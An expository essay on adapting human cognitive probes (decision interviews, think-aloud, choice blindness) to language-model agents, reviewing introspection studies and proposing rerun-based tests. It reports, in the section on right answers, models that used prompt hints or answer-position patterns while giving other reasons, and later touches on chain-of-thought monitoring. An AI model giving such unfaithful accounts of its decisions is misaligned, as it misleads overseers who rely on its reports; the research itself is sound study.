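# Cognitive probes made for people and whether they can be redeveloped for AGI agents

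## What a cognitive probe is and what a valid one must do

A cognitive probe is a question, interruption, task or measurement designed to reveal how a person or system reaches a decision. For example, an investigator might ask a firefighter why she pulled her crew out of a building. A researcher might pause a flight simulator to ask the pilot where the other aircraft are, or track a shopper's eyes along a shelf. Most probes come from psychology and human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with machines and designs the work to suit people.

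In human factors, the phrase can have a narrower meaning. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, uses "cognitive probes" for the follow-up questions in an interview about a real or simulated incident. The questions cover what the expert noticed, how she interpreted it, and which actions she considered and rejected. These interviews belong to cognitive task analysis, a group of methods for identifying the mental skills a job requires. The term "cognitive task analysis" dates from the late 1970s, when machines were taking over physical, repetitive work and leaving people with work that nobody could study just by watching.

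The wider sense of "cognitive probe" also includes what decision researchers call process tracing. *Process-tracing methods in decision making* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) defines it as observation over time before the decision, and surveys methods that range from recording spoken thoughts to tracking mouse movements and scanning the brain. All of these methods measure proxies for a process that nobody can observe directly. Most cognitive probes in this wider sense fall into six families.

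| Family | What it records | Human capacity it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews after the event | An account of cues, judgements and options | Memory of the episode |
| Thinking aloud | Words spoken during the task | Thoughts already in verbal form, ready to speak |
| Interruptions | Answers about the task at a chosen moment | A picture of the situation held in mind |
| Confidence ratings | A number for how sure the person is | A sense of one's own certainty |
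| Laboratory tasks with process records | Choices, and the order and timing of information search | Limited attention, which makes looking selective |
| Physiological measures | Pupil size, skin conductance, heart rate, brain activity | A body that responds to effort and arousal |

Some of these rely on self-knowledge much more than others. *Situation Awareness Assessment Methods*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, describes the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique as a "freeze probe recall method" first made for pilots. It tests situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in the task environment, what it means and what comes next. The pilot has to recall facts about the flight but doesn't have to explain her thinking. Laboratory tasks require even less self-knowledge. A researcher can pick problems on which different strategies lead to different choices and infer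 the strategy from the choice, or can record how the person searches for information. *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* describes a standard contrast between two search patterns. Someone who decides on the first cue that separates the options will compare them cue by cue and stop early, while someone who weighs everything tends to read one option at a time and uses nearly all the information.

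Every entry in the last column is a fact about humans, so a probe used on a machine lacks that support until someone finds a substitute for it.

### Where the question comes from

In *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods*, Leu and Abbass (2018) wrote that people can observe and measure the weather or an aircraft, but can only ask a human being why. That distinction was reasonable at the time, but language models have blurred it. They are technical systems, yet anyone can ask one why it did something and get a fluent answer. It is hard to tell what that answer is evidence of.

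Human factors researchers came to the subject through safety. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that could match people across most intellectual work, using "Prometheus", a fictional AGI invented by the physicist Max Tegmark, as their test case. They reviewed fifteen categories of human factors method and concluded that all of them could contribute to the design of such a system, though some methods would need extension. Their conclusion concerns designing an AGI and managing its risks. Trials on existing systems are needed to establish whether a probe made for people gives valid evidence about a machine's own decisions. A later study by Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) also used an imagined system, applying two risk-analysis methods to an AGI-run uncrewed combat aircraft.

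Human factors researchers disagree about how far their methods will extend to AGI. In 2023, ten of them, including Salmon, each gave written answers to the same questions about AGI. Burns, of the University of Waterloo, expected the discipline's methods to keep extending to the new technology. McLean, of the University of the Sunshine Coast, was more doubtful because most current methods give a static picture and take a long time to carry out, which makes them poorly suited to a system that learns fast. His colleague Read thought that many traditional concepts could become redundant.

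Two of the ten objected to the framing. Cooke, of Arizona State University, rejected the premise that AGI is possible, arguing that people and AI are intelligent in different ways. Cummings, a roboticist at George Mason University, was less worried about AGI than about people who think they already have it. She warned against attributing human qualities to chatbots just because they converse like people. Those chatbots were much weaker than today's agents, but her warning is more pressing for anyone who wants to interview a machine now that machines converse better.

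Cooke's objection matters less here because no system is agreed to be an AGI, so the available evidence concerns language-model agents however that dispute is resolved. Another reason for caution in generalizing beyond these agents is that some researchers propose defining AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally. Two systems could both meet that definition but make decisions in quite different ways, so a probe that worked on one would need to be tested again on the other.

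### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training and then leaves fixed. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every word fragment that might come next. A program picks one fragment at random, weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. A setting called the temperature controls how often the program picks a fragment other than the most likely one. The text the model works from is called its context, and it includes the instructions, the user's request and any text added since. To get from the context to the probabilities, the model computes a vast number of intermediate values, called activations.

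An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, together with its instructions, tools and memory. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out, for example by searching the web or running a program, and adds the result to the context. Many agents also produce written reasoning before they answer or act. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the last action. The model's weights usually do not change during a run, so anything the agent carries forward is in the context or in notes saved elsewhere. On long runs, the software may shorten or drop older text from the context.

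When someone asks an agent at step 40 why it deleted a file at step 12, the model works out a reply from the record of step 12, if the record is still there. This partly resembles remembering, because the model can draw on the activations that belong to the older text as well as on its words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found signs that some models do draw on these activations. Lindsey inserted a stray word, "bread", into an answer by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. When asked about it on the next turn, the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also planted a pattern for "bread" in the activations that preceded the word, the model accepted it as intended.

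An agent is in several respects a better experimental subject than a person. A researcher can copy its state at one step, continue the copy as a separate branch, ask the branch an awkward question, and then discard it without disturbing the original run. The researcher can also start the same task a hundred times and see how the decisions vary, since the text is sampled. Discarding a branch or restarting a task doesn't undo the agent's effects on the outside world, such as a sent email. Anyone who holds the weights can also read the model's activations and change them, though for closed commercial models that is usually only the developer.

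Two other differences make an agent's answers weaker evidence than a person's. The first is that the agent may have read the test. Training text includes a great deal of published psychology, so a model can have already absorbed a well-known questionnaire, its scoring rules and decades of commentary on it. Training text also contains many examples of people introspecting, which, as Lindsey points out, give a model a "playbook" for sounding introspective whether or not it is. The second difference is that developers commonly train models further on ratings of their answers. Raters tend to like an explanation that is clear, modest and plausible, and they rarely have any way to check whether it is true. People also try to please experimenters, but they have not had so many of their answers graded beforehand.

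### What a valid probe must do

The first requirement is construct validity, the degree to which a measurement reflects the property it is said to measure. A spelling test read aloud to a child who hears badly has poor construct validity, because it partly tests hearing. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a similar problem in AI, where a questionnaire could score a model low on sexism while its behaviour stays biased, and a developer who trusted the score might release the model. The paper recommends adapting and revalidating human tests before interpreting a model's scores. Even then, equal scores might not mean the same thing for a person and a model, a problem known as measurement invariance.

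A probe should also leave the decision process unchanged. Reactivity is a change in that process caused by measuring it, as when people breathe differently once they start counting their breaths. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues treat it as part of a broader "distortion risk", which also covers people's responses to being watched and artificial settings such as a brain scanner. They add that for most methods, nobody has systematically measured the distortion. For agents, branches remove part of the problem because a question put to a branch cannot disturb the original run. However, the question can still shape the answer within the branch, and branches do not help with a probe that has to operate inside the run, such as an instruction to write out every consideration before acting.

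Probes that rely on self-report raise a harder issue, because a report can be faithful without being grounded. A report is faithful if it matches how the system actually decides, and grounded if it is caused by the process it describes. Suppose a shopper chose her jam by price and says so. Her report is faithful, but if she says "by price" only because everyone in her family says that, it is not grounded, since she would have said the same had she chosen by the label. Lindsey gives a similar example for language models. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for such models, because it learned to say so in training and not because it inspected its own workings.

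An ungrounded report can be right many times and then fail when conditions change and the system decides in an unusual way, which is the case an investigator cares about. Testing for grounding requires altering the internal state and checking whether the report changes with it. Lindsey did this by adding the activation pattern for a known concept, such as text in capitals, and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In the capitals example, the model reported the injected thought before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Even at the best location and strength of injection, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time.

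Even the successes may show only that the model detected something unusual, not that it detected a change to its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, noticed that Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. They added a third kind of trial, in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered the activations directly. Four openly available models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when explicitly instructed to tell odd prompts from injections. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models Lindsey tested, so the result weakens the general claim but doesn't settle whether it holds for those models.

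### Access that an outsider lacks

The best reason to question an agent whose whole transcript is available would be privileged access, meaning information about itself that a system has and that an outside observer who sees the same inputs and outputs lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives hunger as an everyday example. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to infer it from your face or from what you tell them.

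The outside-reader control tests for privileged access. A second model or a person sees the same text as the agent and answers the same probe. If this reader does as well as the agent, the agent's answer gives no evidence of privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He correctly announces that he has a fever, but anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer.

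Their experiment has the same structure. Earlier work had suggested that a model could write a sentence and then report whether its temperature setting was high or low. Song and colleagues asked four models for "factual" or "crazy" sentences at many settings. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the real setting. When other models judged the same sentences, the models that wrote them were no more accurate than the others, and none did better than guessing.

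Later work tightened the control by limiting what a reader could infer from the text. Aoki and colleagues had models repeat one fixed sentence for fifty turns while trying to raise a score computed from their activations, without telling them what the score measured. Because the visible text stayed the same, only information from inside the model could help. Some settings showed statistically significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent across four models and three datasets. Singh and colleagues re-examined tests in which models predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models.

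There is evidence on the other side. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs could. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in frontier (the most capable) models, though success did not transfer straightforwardly between models or tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall results as mixed, which seems right. Much of the negative evidence comes from small or older models and does not establish a limit for the strongest ones.

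If an agent only matches the reader in this control, its report may still be true, but it adds nothing to the transcript. Even beating the reader doesn't show that the agent is introspecting in any strong sense. Singh and colleagues note that Binder's model could have won by simulating itself, running the same calculation again. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. Its reports could be reliable and caused by the right thing without any self-monitoring. Such a rule might be good enough for someone who only wants a dependable alarm, but it would be poor evidence that the system can explain its decisions.

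### A right answer may have played no part in the decision

A correct answer to a probe does not show that the information affected what the person or agent did. A driver stopped at the roadside can state the speed limit by reading the sign in front of him, though he may have been driving at the speed of the car ahead. Agents are often in the same position. An agent that has booked a flight can answer a question about the airline's baggage rule by finding the rule in its context, even if it chose the flight on price alone. A pilot who answers from memory at least shows that she had retained the information, whereas an agent that can still read its context shows only that the information was available.

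The reverse also happens. In experiments described by *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers put hints about the answer in models' prompts. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. In an earlier experiment, the example questions always had the correct answer in first position. Models picked up the pattern but generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their choices.

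In these cases, changing the input exposed the influence. Anyone probing an agent can do the same by changing the baggage rule in a branch, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the agent books a different flight. Because the text is sampled, one changed booking could be chance, so the comparison needs many branches with each version of the rule. If the bookings are the same under both versions, that change to the rule had no detectable effect on the choice, even if the agent can recite the rule perfectly.

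## Interviews after a decision

In the Critical Decision Method, an interviewer takes an expert through one difficult incident several times, asking increasingly specific questions. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor described the method in 1989. They started from J. C. Flanagan's critical incident technique, a 1954 method for collecting accounts of what people did in important episodes, and added probes about what the expert noticed and how she told one kind of situation from another. Early interviewees included fire commanders, tank platoon leaders, paramedics, engineers and computer programmers.

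### Four passes through one incident

In *Cognitive Task Analysis*, Brown, Power and Gore (2024) call the method one of the two most widely used forms of cognitive task analysis and divide it into four passes, or "sweeps". The interviewer begins by agreeing on an incident with the expert. It should be a hard case, the expert must have made the decision herself, and her actions must have affected the outcome. In a study of intensive care, for example, Power and colleagues asked hospital consultants to describe a referral that the medical specialties had disagreed about. The expert then tells the story from start to finish, and the interviewer speaks only to bring her back to the subject.

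On the second pass, the interviewer retells the story to the interviewee, warns her that his notes probably contain mistakes, and asks her to correct them. Together they put the events in order and mark the turning points. Power and Alison interviewed 31 people about command decisions in emergencies and asked them to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and name the key scenes.

Most of the cognitive probes come in the third pass. At each turning point, the interviewer asks which cues were present or missing, what they meant, what the expert expected to happen, what she was trying to achieve, which options she weighed and what she was unsure of. The interviewer may also ask whether the situation was typical or reminded her of an earlier one. A fire commander who first said that a house "felt wrong" might now recall that the floor was very hot but the fire was oddly quiet.

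In the last pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions. In the intensive care study, the interviewers asked what a novice might have done, what the consultant would do differently with hindsight, and what advice she would give to someone facing a similar case.

This method depends on the expert remembering what happened and knowing what influenced her decision. Telling the story more than once helps her correct the order of events, but it doesn't help her recognize what influenced her. Her account can be reliable, in that she names the same cue every time, and still be wrong. Her answers to "what if" questions are also opinions, since nobody can rerun the fire with a cooler floor to check them. Brown and colleagues recommend the method for discovery and the early stages of a theory, but think it poorly suited to testing a theory or comparing two groups numerically.

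### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. On their account, someone who has to give a reason uses general theories about why people do things to look for a plausible cause. The answer is right when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible.

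In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. The pairs doubled the rate of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave a pair as a reason for their answer, even though nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

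An older experiment by Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, comes closer to an incident interview. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he brushed past one cord and set it swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third credited the swinging cord. Some participants had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

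In the choice blindness experiments of Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people explained choices they had not made. Participants picked the more attractive of two women's faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% of all swaps were still undetected after the experiment ended. Some participants gave reasons that were true only of the rejected face. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that explanations of real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in features such as certainty, specificity and emotion.

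Forgetting alone again does not seem to explain choice blindness, judging by the finding in the title of *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also reports pupil measurements and behaviour that suggest some people may notice the swap without saying so.

These findings don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected errors, although they add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective and that their data could reflect demand characteristics, the hints in an experiment that lead participants to say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

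The same critique objected to Nisbett and Wilson treating matching answers from participants and outside observers as evidence against self-knowledge. If a man says he left a party because of the noise, and a stranger who hears about the party guesses the same reason, the man may still know his reason directly. This also limits the outside-reader control for agents, because a tie between the reader and the agent doesn't refute privileged access.

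### Comparing stated reasons with actual choices

A better test needs a measure of the real reasons that doesn't depend on what anyone says. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) inferred those reasons from people's choices. Each participant made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, which varied on nine attributes, such as a home's size or traffic noise. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers calculated which weights best explained their choices. The researchers allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute, because only 40% of participants weighed everything in the textbook way. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, which could make an accurate report look wrong.

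The stated and inferred weights matched well. The average correlation within a person, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which makes a near-perfect score easy. Without such participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were worse at reporting which combination of shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% got it fully right, compared with 17% expected by chance.

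Morris and colleagues also ran a control in which other participants saw all of one person's choices and tried to state her weights. These participants were offered a bonus for accuracy, which the original choosers were not. Their average correlations were still lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers apparently knew something that their choices did not reveal. The choosers' result for homes would have surprised the profession, since the 147 decision scientists whom the team asked to predict it guessed 0.44 on average.

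These conditions made it easier for participants to describe their choices accurately. They knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and they reported straight afterwards against a set list of attributes. An expert in an incident interview has neither advantage. Participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits the team measured predicted who would do well, so an interviewer cannot tell in advance whose account to trust.

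The two bodies of evidence may be compatible. *People confabulate with high confidence* proposes that people invent reasons when a decision rests on weak internal evidence. A slight preference between two strangers' faces could be such a decision, while a strong dislike of traffic noise would not. If so, people would tend to invent reasons for close calls, which are the decisions an interviewer most wants explained.

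### What models can say about themselves

A person's answer to a "what if" question is hard to check. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) put a simple version of the question to language models, whose answers are easy to check. They showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict one property of the answer it would give, such as the second letter or whether the number would be even. The model could not write out the answer or any reasoning first. The researchers gave it the same prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with its prediction.

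Without further training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. After further training on examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% against 36.6%. When the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old, 35.4% against 21.7%.

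The advantage disappeared when models had to predict whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer, which is much closer to what an interviewer wants to know. Llama was 74.5% accurate about its own answers, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate about Llama's. Models also did no better than simple guessing when the answer was long, such as when they predicted the name of the main character in a story they would write. An agent's decision after 40 steps is probably more like the story than the second letter. Binder and colleagues also point out that someone who wants to know what a model would do in a situation can simply run it.

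In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) found no such advantage in models without special training. They tested 21 openly available models on pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, which made one sentence grammatical and the other not. The probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences show which it is more likely to produce. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model can consult its own knowledge, the two measures should agree closely. Both usually favoured the grammatical sentence, but across the harder pairs, the strength of a model's preference on one measure correlated only weakly with its strength on the other, never above 0.25.

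A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a model of the same design trained from a different random starting point, which counts against self-knowledge. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that Binder's models may have done well partly because they differed from each other in many ways, which would give each an advantage in predicting its own behaviour without introspection. They also note that Binder's models had been trained to predict their own behaviour. Larger closed models might behave differently, and the two results can both be true if self-prediction has to be taught.

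### Models with hidden preferences

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether a model can explain an answer rather than just predict it. Its design was much like that of Morris, who also worked on this study. The team gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess, then asked the models to state them.

The preferences belonged to 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. The options in each case varied on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. With the attribute values on a common scale, an option's score was

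score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value on that attribute. The character always chose the option with the higher score. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training examples. They then gave the models 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to find the weights that best explained what the models chose. These inferred weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely taken on the characters' preferences.

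The researchers then interviewed each model in fresh conversations, where it could not see its earlier choices. They asked it to imagine making a decision for a character and to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They asked ten times per character and averaged the answers. The reported weights correlated with the inferred weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, without the preference training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out common sense as the main explanation for the higher correlations.

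A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the inferred weights. This is well above zero, but too low to justify trusting any single explanation. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. This training raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75.

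The improvement also carried over to preferences that the researchers had not planted. They asked the models to choose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, so the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what these characters would like. Training on the original characters raised the accuracy of reports about the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the common sense that guides a guess about which cereal Valjean would buy could also guide a guess about how much he cares about sugar, so an outside reader might do well too.

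Plunkett and colleagues say that the trained models did about as well as people, whose best reported correlation is around 0.80. The comparison is loose because the human figure averages correlations within individuals, each over nine attributes, of which many people used only one, while the model figure pools 500 attributes from 100 kinds of decision.

They also say that they did not test whether the models introspect. In learning to choose like Macbeth, a model may also have learned to describe Macbeth's tastes, in which case its report could be faithful without being grounded. The two kinds of learning can at least happen at different times, since *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found that accurate reports emerged much later in an open model's training than the choices they described.

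The researchers could score the self-reports only because they had enough choices to calculate the weights, and anyone with that many choices can calculate the weights without asking the model. Self-reports would be most useful for rare decisions, if a model that had reported accurately on common decisions also did so on rare ones. The experiment didn't test that. It also involved only single choices between two options, with no tools and no long run of earlier steps.

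### The same interview for an agent

These results suggest keeping the interviewer's questions but treating the answers as hypotheses. An agent's explanation is an easy way to find cues worth testing, and unlike the fire commander, the agent can be put back in the same situation to test them. The table adapts the Critical Decision Method accordingly. It is a proposal based on the experiments above, none of which included a full interview with an agent in the middle of a long task.

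| Step or probe | With a person | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | The expert recalls a hard case | The investigator picks a run from the logs by a rule set in advance |
| Timeline | Expert and interviewer reconstruct the order of events | The investigator reads the order from the log and saves the agent's state before each decision |
| Cues | "What did you notice?" | Put the question to a branch and to an outside reader, then alter the cues they name and some they leave out |
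| Goals | "What were you trying to achieve?" | Set up choices on which the stated goal and a rival goal favour different options |
| Options | "What else did you consider?" | Continue many branches from the same state and count what they choose |
| Experience | "Did it remind you of an earlier case?" | Remove any past case or saved note that the agent retrieved, and rerun |
| "What if" | The expert imagines the incident without the cue | Rerun the decision without the cue |

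Some of these conversions lose information. Counting the choices across branches shows what the agent might do, but it misses any option that the agent considers and always rejects. The agent's written reasoning may mention such an option, but that evidence has its own problems. The experience probe covers only what the agent read or retrieved during the run. If the agent says that a case reminds it of others it has handled, and the log contains no others, the investigator has nothing to remove. Testing the influence of training would require retraining the model, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

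An agent's timeline is easier to reconstruct than a person's, but the full log may contain documents that had already dropped out of the agent's context when it made the decision. The investigator needs a copy of the exact text in the model's context at each step.

With an agent, the investigator can also keep earlier answers from influencing later ones. A person who gives the hot floor as the reason for a decision on the first pass will tend to repeat it on the third. An agent can be asked each question in a fresh branch, where it has not seen its other answers. If ten branches give four different reasons for the same decision, it is useful to know that before paying for reruns.

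Choice blindness can be used to check the interview itself. The investigator edits a branch so that the agent appears to have chosen the other option, then asks why. If the agent explains this false choice as specifically and confidently as its real one, then specificity and confidence are not evidence that an explanation is true. The agent might reasonably accept the edit, because the log is its main evidence of what it did. Lindsey's experiment with the planted word "bread" suggests that some models have a little evidence beyond the log.

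### A rerun with the cue removed

Suppose a company's purchasing agent chooses Marsh over Harlow as its supplier of bearings. When asked why, it says Harlow's late deliveries decided the matter. An investigator returns to the state just before the decision and reruns it 200 times with Harlow's delivery record in place. The agent chooses Marsh in 90% of the runs. The investigator then removes the record and reruns the decision another 200 times.

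Say that the agent now chooses Marsh in 70 of the 200 reruns, or 35%. The drop is 55 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The record influenced the choice, and to that extent the agent's explanation is faithful. It is a little less certain that the record "decided" the choice in the original run. The agent chooses Marsh in 90 of every 100 runs with the record and 35 of every 100 without it, so at least 55 of the 90 depended on the record. The original run was probably one of them, but up to 35 of the 90 might have ended with Marsh anyway.

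It is also unclear which part of the record affected the choice. The record may have contained a complaint about quality as well as the dates. Removing it may also have introduced a new cue, if the agent became suspicious of a supplier with no delivery history. The investigator can check by replacing the record with one that shows the same deliveries arriving on time, and then with one that keeps the late dates but has no complaint. An on-time record is positive evidence for Harlow, so it should change the choice more than a blank would, and the two results together are more informative than either alone.

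Deleting a record also doesn't remove copies of the cue it contained. If the agent wrote "Harlow is often late" in its notes at step 9, deleting the record at step 30 leaves that note in place. The investigator has to remove every trace of the cue or restart from before the agent read the record. Restarting is more thorough, but the agent may then read different documents, so the comparison would involve more than one cue.

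Even a large and clean effect doesn't show that the explanation is grounded. Late deliveries are an obvious reason to avoid a supplier, and an agent that picks the most plausible item in the file would often be right, as Nisbett and Wilson said of people. An outside reader who sees the same file would probably name the late deliveries too. The investigator therefore needs many decisions, including some where an obvious cue has no effect and some where an odd one has a large effect. She can then compare the influence the agent claims for each cue with the influence measured in the reruns, and check whether the agent's claims are more accurate than the reader's. Nisbett and Wilson did something similar with people when they deleted passages from an extract of John Updike's *Rabbit, Run*. The deletions had no detectable effect on the story's emotional impact, though readers credited at least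 some of the passages with a strong one. They needed separate groups of readers for this, because having read one version would affect how a person responded to another.

Suppose instead that the agent still chooses Marsh in 176 of the 200 reruns, or 88%. The drop of 2 points has a margin of about 6 either way, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a drop of up to 8 points. Detecting a true 2-point drop with reasonable confidence would take roughly 3,800 reruns of each version. Most purposes don't require that precision, because a cue that shifts the choice by a few points did not decide it in the ordinary sense.

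The agent's explanation may still be true even if removing the delivery record barely changes its choice, because the file may contain a second reason that is enough by itself. Suppose Harlow had also failed a safety inspection. Either record would then be enough to rule Harlow out, so removing only one would barely change the choice. If the investigator tested one cue at a time, she would conclude that neither mattered. She has to remove both, and the invented figures below show what she might find.

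| Late-delivery record | Failed inspection | Agent chooses Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 90% |
| Removed | Present | 88% |
| Present | Removed | 89% |
| Removed | Removed | 30% |

Here either cue is enough to turn the agent against Harlow. If the last figure had been 87%, neither cue would have had a noticeable effect, and there would be strong reason to doubt the explanation.

Cues can also affect a decision only in combination. Late deliveries reported in one document might matter to the agent only because it read in another that the factory holds no spare stock. Removing either document could then cut the rate at which the agent chooses Marsh from 90% to 35%. The two drops add up to 110 points, more than the original 90, so it makes no sense to assign each cue a share of the decision.

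The number of reruns needed to test every combination of cues grows quickly. Ten cues make 1,024 versions of the file, and running each version 200 times would take 204,800 reruns. To reduce this number, the investigator can remove a random half of the cues on each rerun and use regression to estimate the effect of each cue and each pair, much as Morris and Plunkett inferred weights from choices between options that varied on many attributes at once. The investigator can also use the agent's own explanation to shorten the list of cues, provided the list still includes some that the agent never mentioned.

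In the case of the failed inspection, "late deliveries decided it" is more incomplete than false. The interviewer can follow up by asking whether the agent would still have chosen Marsh if Harlow had always delivered on time. The faithful answer is yes, because of the inspection.

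## Thinking aloud and written reasoning

A person who thinks aloud says what is on her mind while she works, so nobody has to rely on her memory of it later. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head might say "24 times 30, 720 … 24 times 6, 144 … so 864". Her words show that she split 36 into 30 and 6, which the answer alone would not reveal.

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed an approach called protocol analysis, which sets out when the words people say while thinking aloud count as evidence. On their account, short-term memory briefly holds the thoughts a person is attending to. If those thoughts are already in words, she can say them with hardly any extra effort. If she is thinking in pictures, she first has to find words, which slows her down but should not change the order of her thoughts. But having to explain why she is taking a step can change what she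 does next, because she must look for reasons she might never have considered otherwise. Researchers who follow Ericsson and Simon therefore ask people to say whatever comes to mind, but don't ask them for reasons. They also expect gaps, because people can carry out well-practised steps without attending to them.

*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best, which found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their behaviour, though some individual studies had found such changes. Wurgaft and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. They asked 640 people to think aloud while trying to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic, and gave another 60 people the same task without asking them to think aloud. On the same problems, the people thinking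 aloud solved 49% and the others 53%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those thinking aloud were also slower, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7. Each problem had a three-minute limit, so being slower could by itself have kept them from solving a few.

The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking slowed people down without changing their approach. But the comparison group had only 60 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The researchers also discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings because those contained nothing relevant to the task, even though software prompted anyone who went quiet to speak up.

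### Text that does part of the work

Like a person thinking aloud, a model reasoning in writing sets out steps towards an answer before giving it. But a person who says "720" partway through a calculation is reporting a number she already has in mind, whereas a model may need the written "720" to continue. The model does a limited amount of calculation for each word fragment, but it can build on what it has already written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this as a form of working memory. A transformer can't complete a long enough chain of dependent steps without using the text it writes.

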